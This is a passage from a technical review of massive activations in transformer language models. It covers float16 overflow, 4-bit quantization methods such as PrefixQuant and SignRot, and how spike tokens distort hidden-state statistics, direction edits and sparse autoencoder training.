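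Massive activations are much harder to avoid within the standard design. They appeared with all four feed-forward designs, and the changes to the attention heads that shrank them also raised perplexity. So a transformer with RMSNorm before each block, ungated softmax attention and AdamW tends to develop them, even if it could predict just as well without them. Shangwen Sun et al. see them as a product of this architecture that the model then uses.

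The tests are more compatible with the view that models need what massive activations help to achieve. A model could need a way to silence an attention head without needing an activation as large as 3,818. Sandwich normalisation and DyT keep the attention sinks, and gates reduce the output of heads, which is apparently what the sinks do. None of the successful designs removes both the massive activations and every substitute for them.

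Equal perplexity also doesn't guarantee equal performance on other tests. Shangwen Sun et al. report no results on question sets or long texts for their variants, and the GPT-2 model with explicit biases matched the standard one in loss but not on HellaSwag. OLMo-2-7B is still the best evidence that a fully trained model can work without massive activations, but it differs from its predecessor in several ways, so it doesn't show how any single change would affect performance.

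## Working with models that have massive activations

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so designs that avoid massive activations don't help them. They have to work around these activations, mainly when they run the model in low precision or compute statistics on its hidden states.

### Overflow in float16

Unsloth's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), a post from a fine-tuning software company, shows activations above float16's limit of 65,504 in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In float16, these activations become infinite, and so do gradients during fine-tuning.

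One infinite value can make the whole output unusable. RMSNorm divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number" (NaN). The next matrix mixes all channels, so the token's query, key and value become NaN, and attention spreads the NaNs to every later token. This shows up as a NaN loss, usually on almost any text, because massive activations vary little from one text to another.

Bfloat16 also uses 16 bits and reaches about $10^{38}$, but its values are more widely spaced. Near 2,622 they are 16 apart, compared with 2 in float16. The coarser rounding shouldn't matter for a massive activation, since setting the activation to its mean usually changes it by more and does almost no harm.

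Older graphics cards such as the T4 and V100 multiply matrices quickly in float16 but not in bfloat16. On these cards, Unsloth keeps the activations between operations in bfloat16, multiplies matrices in float16, and does other steps such as normalisation in float32. Normalisation needs the wider range even in models with much smaller spikes, because RMSNorm squares every channel, and the square of 2,622 is about 6.9 million.

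In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 models on the same 5,000 texts to see which are at risk. The table gives values from one representative layer per model, so a model's overall peak can be higher.

| Model | Largest activation | Relative to the float16 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 245,760 | 3.8 |
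| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.002 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of massive activations across model families. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models don't meet the usual threshold for them. Their gated attention may be the reason, but the survey can't separate its effect from those of other changes.

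A peak activation just below the limit leaves too little margin. In repeated samples of 1,000 texts, the peak had a standard deviation of up to 10% of its mean. Further training can also raise the peak. In Ling-mini, it grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. It's therefore worth measuring the peak again in bfloat16 or float32 after fine-tuning.

### One scale for many values

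Quantization saves more memory and time by storing numbers as small integers that share a scale $s$. With 8 bits, a common version is

$$x_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathrm{round}(x/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|x|}{127},$$

and the model uses $s\,x_{\mathrm{int}}$ in place of $x$. If one scale has to cover 2,622, each step is about 20.6. A typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero, as does everything below 10.3. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state with this peak, the hundredth-largest activation is 10.6, so only about a hundred activations would stay above zero.

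Using a separate quantization scale for each token confines the large rounding errors to the spike tokens. If an ordinary token's largest value is 5, its quantization step is about 0.04, and 0.2 becomes 0.197. The spike token's small values still round to zero, but RMSNorm would have shrunk them to about 0.004 anyway.

*PLoQ* (2026), which proposes a 4-bit method, describes one scale per token as standard. The model must compute these scales while it runs. When several processors share the work, they must also exchange the scales, as *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) points out. A single fixed scale avoids both steps.

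With only 4 bits, rounding error remains a problem even with separate scales. In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this error in the output of LLaMA2-7B's second layer and found that two of 2,048 tokens accounted for 94.7% of the squared error. This shows where rounding is worst, but squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the figure doesn't measure those tokens' share of the harm to predictions. The vector that is hard to round is the input to $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in the step-up block. It has entries above 1,500, and no RMSNorm is applied to it before the multiplication.

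### Computing the spike tokens in advance

Because massive activations are nearly constant, a few fixed tokens can carry them for every text. Several methods from 2024 use this idea. PrefixQuant works as follows:

1. Run the model on sample texts and find the largest value at each token. Flag tokens where it exceeds 64 times the median over all tokens.
2. Count the flagged tokens per text, and note which tokens other than the first are flagged most often.
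3. Form a prefix from that many of the most frequent ones, and add a BOS token at its end.
4. Run the unquantized model once on the prefix and store the keys and values from every layer in full precision.
5. Let the quantized model attend to these stored keys and values at the start of every text.

Because of the causal mask, these keys and values don't depend on the text that follows, so they can be reused for every text. Llama-3-8B needs only a BOS token. LLaMA2-7B gets a period, a newline and a BOS token, which fits the earlier finding that its first period has massive activations even after a BOS token.

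In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, the prefix reduced the largest entry from over 1,500 to about 0.07. In Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights and activations, it lowered perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53 with a separate scale for each token, and from 141 to 7.93 with one fixed scale. The unquantized model has a perplexity of 6.14.

The same idea works differently in vision encoders, where the outliers tend to emerge in the middle layers. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) therefore proposes inserting stored keys and values at those layers and deleting the sink tokens the model forms itself.

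### Four-bit results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work rotates the vectors instead. If $H$ is an orthogonal matrix, then $XW = (XH)(H^{-1}W)$, so the only error comes from quantizing $XH$ and $H^{-1}W$, not from the rotation. A Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, spreads one huge entry evenly over the whole vector.

*SignRot* (Gim, Kim et al., 2026) explains why this isn't enough. At a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, the vector before $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ has 11,008 entries, one of which is 1,510. After rotation, this entry adds either $+14.4$ or $-14.4$ to every entry of the new vector, since $1510/\sqrt{11008} \approx 14.4$. The other entries together add values with a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the rotated values form two narrow clusters with a wide gap between them.

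Four bits provide 16 levels. If these levels span both clusters, near $-14.4$ and $+14.4$, each step is about 2.2 and rounding erases most of the remainder. SignRot flips the signs of half the columns so that all entries lie near $+14.4$. An offset then places the 16 levels around that cluster, which reduces the step to about 0.3. One run on a sample text is enough to find the outlier channel.

The table shows WikiText perplexity with 4-bit weights, activations, and stored keys and values. QuaRot uses random rotations, while SpinQuant and DartQuant learn some of theirs. The last row comes from separate experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues.

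| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (16-bit) | 5.47 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 8.16 | 6.60 |
| QuaRot with SignRot | 6.09 | 7.85 | 5.88 |
| SpinQuant | 6.08 | 7.85 | 6.38 |
| SpinQuant with SignRot | 6.09 | 7.87 | 5.45 |
| DartQuant | 5.97 | 7.49 | 4.93 |
| DartQuant with SignRot | 5.94 | 7.40 | 4.86 |
| PrefixQuant | 5.93 | 7.26 | 4.16 |

DartQuant with SignRot has the lowest perplexity among the rotation methods, but SignRot improves DartQuant only slightly. Part of SignRot's advantage over QuaRot comes from the offset, which on its own lowers QuaRot's perplexity on Llama-3-70B from 6.60 to 6.16. With the offset already applied, flipping the signs lowers perplexity by a further 0.28 on that model in a single run, but by only 0.01 on LLaMA2-7B and 0.06 on Llama-3-8B, averaged over ten runs.

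PrefixQuant, the older prefix method, has the lowest perplexity in all three columns. The comparison isn't controlled, because PrefixQuant also fine-tunes the weights and Gim and colleagues don't use it as a baseline. But the results give no reason to think that rotation has made prefixes obsolete. Either way, the practical gain from using 4 bits is considerable. LLaMA2-7B with QuaRot and SignRot runs 1.65 times as fast as in 16 bits, and its peak memory falls from 13.8 to 4.3 gigabytes.

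Stored keys and values are hard to quantize for a different reason, which is that spike tokens tend to have unusually small ones. A quantization step that suits ordinary keys is coarse for a spike token's key, which matters because many heads attend to that token. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) describes finding such tokens during quantization and keeping their keys and values in full precision. *KVSink* (2025) predicts the sink tokens from the model's outlier channels and the layers where those outliers emerge. *OScaR* (2026) argues that mixing precisions adds overhead, and proposes rotating and rescaling all tokens instead.

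Prefixes can fail in several ways:

- **The prefix lacks a delimiter that the model uses.** A token in the text itself still has a largest value far above the median.
- **The model drops the prefix when its memory fills up.** Perplexity is normal at first and jumps when the text exceeds the window, as Xiao and colleagues saw when they discarded the first tokens.
- **Someone fine-tunes the model but keeps the old prefix.** The stored keys and values no longer match those from a fresh run.

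### Statistics on hidden states

Massive activations can distort an analysis even at full precision. In the made-up 100-token text from the discussion of compression, the first token has LLaMA2-7B's two larger massive activations, and every other activation has a magnitude of 0.2. We can also assume that the ordinary tokens' activation vectors point in unrelated directions.

| Statistic | All tokens | Without the first token |
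|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean vector | 30 | 1.3 |
| Mean length of a token's vector | 43 | 12.8 |
| Root-mean-square length | 305 | 12.8 |
| Cosine similarity of two ordinary tokens after subtracting the mean | 0.85 | about 0 |
| Variance along the first principal component | 99.8% | about 1% |

The cosine similarity is the most misleading of these, because subtracting the mean here gives 99 unrelated tokens a large shared component instead of removing what they have in common. A mean vector length far above the median is a good warning sign.

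Real models show the same effect on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first component accounts for 96.7% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but only 3.9% without the first position. Gemma-2-2B has no massive activations when no BOS token is added, and, as expected, the share is then about 9% with or without the first position.

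Llama-3.1-8B shows the risk of relying on position alone. Without an added BOS token, the share falls only from 98.2% to 91.3%, and leaving out special tokens as well makes no further difference. Other tokens must still dominate, though the figures don't show which ones.

For statistics about the content of a text, it makes sense to exclude the first token in every model that has massive activations there. In LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral, where some delimiters also have massive activations, it makes sense to exclude only those occurrences. Excluding every period for LLaMA2-7B would discard mostly ordinary tokens. A study of attention sinks needs the tokens with massive activations and can report them separately.

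The first token isn't always at index zero, because padding may come before it when texts of different lengths share a batch. Unsloth also notes that Gemma 3's chat template adds a BOS token, so the text starts with two if the tokenizer adds another. In the small Gemma-2 models, a BOS token has massive activations at any position, so dropping only the first of two could leave massive activations in the data.

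### Removing a direction

Spike tokens also matter when researchers edit hidden states. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to the next. In each of 22 open models, a single direction per layer carried most of the effect. To remove a direction $u$ of length 1, Armstrong replaced each token's component along it with the average $m$ for ordinary text:

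$$h \leftarrow h - \left(h\cdot u - m\right)u$$

This can change a spike token drastically. Suppose $u$ has a value of 0.1 in the channel that holds 2,622, zero in the other spike channel, and about 0.016 in each of the rest. The token's component along $u$ is then about 262. Removing it changes every ordinary channel by about 4, which is 20 times the usual magnitude of those channels.

The table shows the increase in perplexity for 19 instruction-tuned models, and the share of single yes/no answers that stayed the same when Armstrong left the first token unedited.

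| Model | Increase, every position edited | Increase, first token spared | Answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 91% |
| Other 14 models | at most 9% | about 1% or less | 78–99% |

Leaving the first token unedited limited the increase to at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and the edit still removed at least 86% of the effect between questions. Editing fewer layers or removing only part of the direction gave a much worse trade-off. Low perplexity isn't a complete check, because two Qwen3 models still changed over a third of their single answers (last column).

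The size of the change at the first token doesn't explain which models have the largest increase in perplexity (correlation 0.01). The increase correlated better with how closely the direction matched the first principal component of ordinary text (0.73). So the example above shows how an edit can disturb a spike token, but not how much the edit harms the model.

Armstrong also tried sparing every position whose vector was more than ten times the median length. This worked less well, leaving an increase of 161% in Gemma-2-27B, possibly because this model has large values in the same channels at every token. These raise the median, so the first token may fall below the cutoff in some layers. It's safer to spare the first token by position and use vector length only to find other spike tokens.

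### Training sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden-state vector from a few active features out of thousands, in the hope that people can interpret the features. Training usually minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. In the made-up text above, the spike token's squared length is about 57,000 times that of an ordinary token, so an error of 1% of the spike token's length would add more to the loss than failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all.

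Researchers differ on whether to drop the first token. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, excluded activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. It then scaled the remaining vectors to a mean squared length of 1. The order matters because scaling with the spike token included would shrink the ordinary vectors in the example to a length of about 0.04.

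By contrast, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training on unscaled Pythia-70M vectors from all 128 positions of each text. Each batch of 256 vectors contains two first tokens on average. The training procedure limits the size of each gradient, so a spike token can't cause a huge update. But if a spike token dominates the batch, the limit also reduces how much the autoencoder learns from the other vectors.

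Massive activations can also affect comparisons between autoencoders. For Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a top-50 sharing score using two random seeds. Removing one principal component raised the score from 4% to 86%. Removing up to 50 gave scores between 74% and 90%, so most of the change came from the first. A low score may therefore reflect a few huge values rather than a real disagreement about features.

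Dropping the first token from the autoencoder's training data can cause problems when researchers insert the autoencoder's output back into the model. Because the autoencoder was not trained on spike tokens, it may reconstruct them so poorly that the effect is like setting the massive activations to zero. A sharp rise in the model's perplexity despite a small reconstruction error on ordinary tokens is a sign of this problem. Researchers can avoid it by keeping the original vector at each excluded position.
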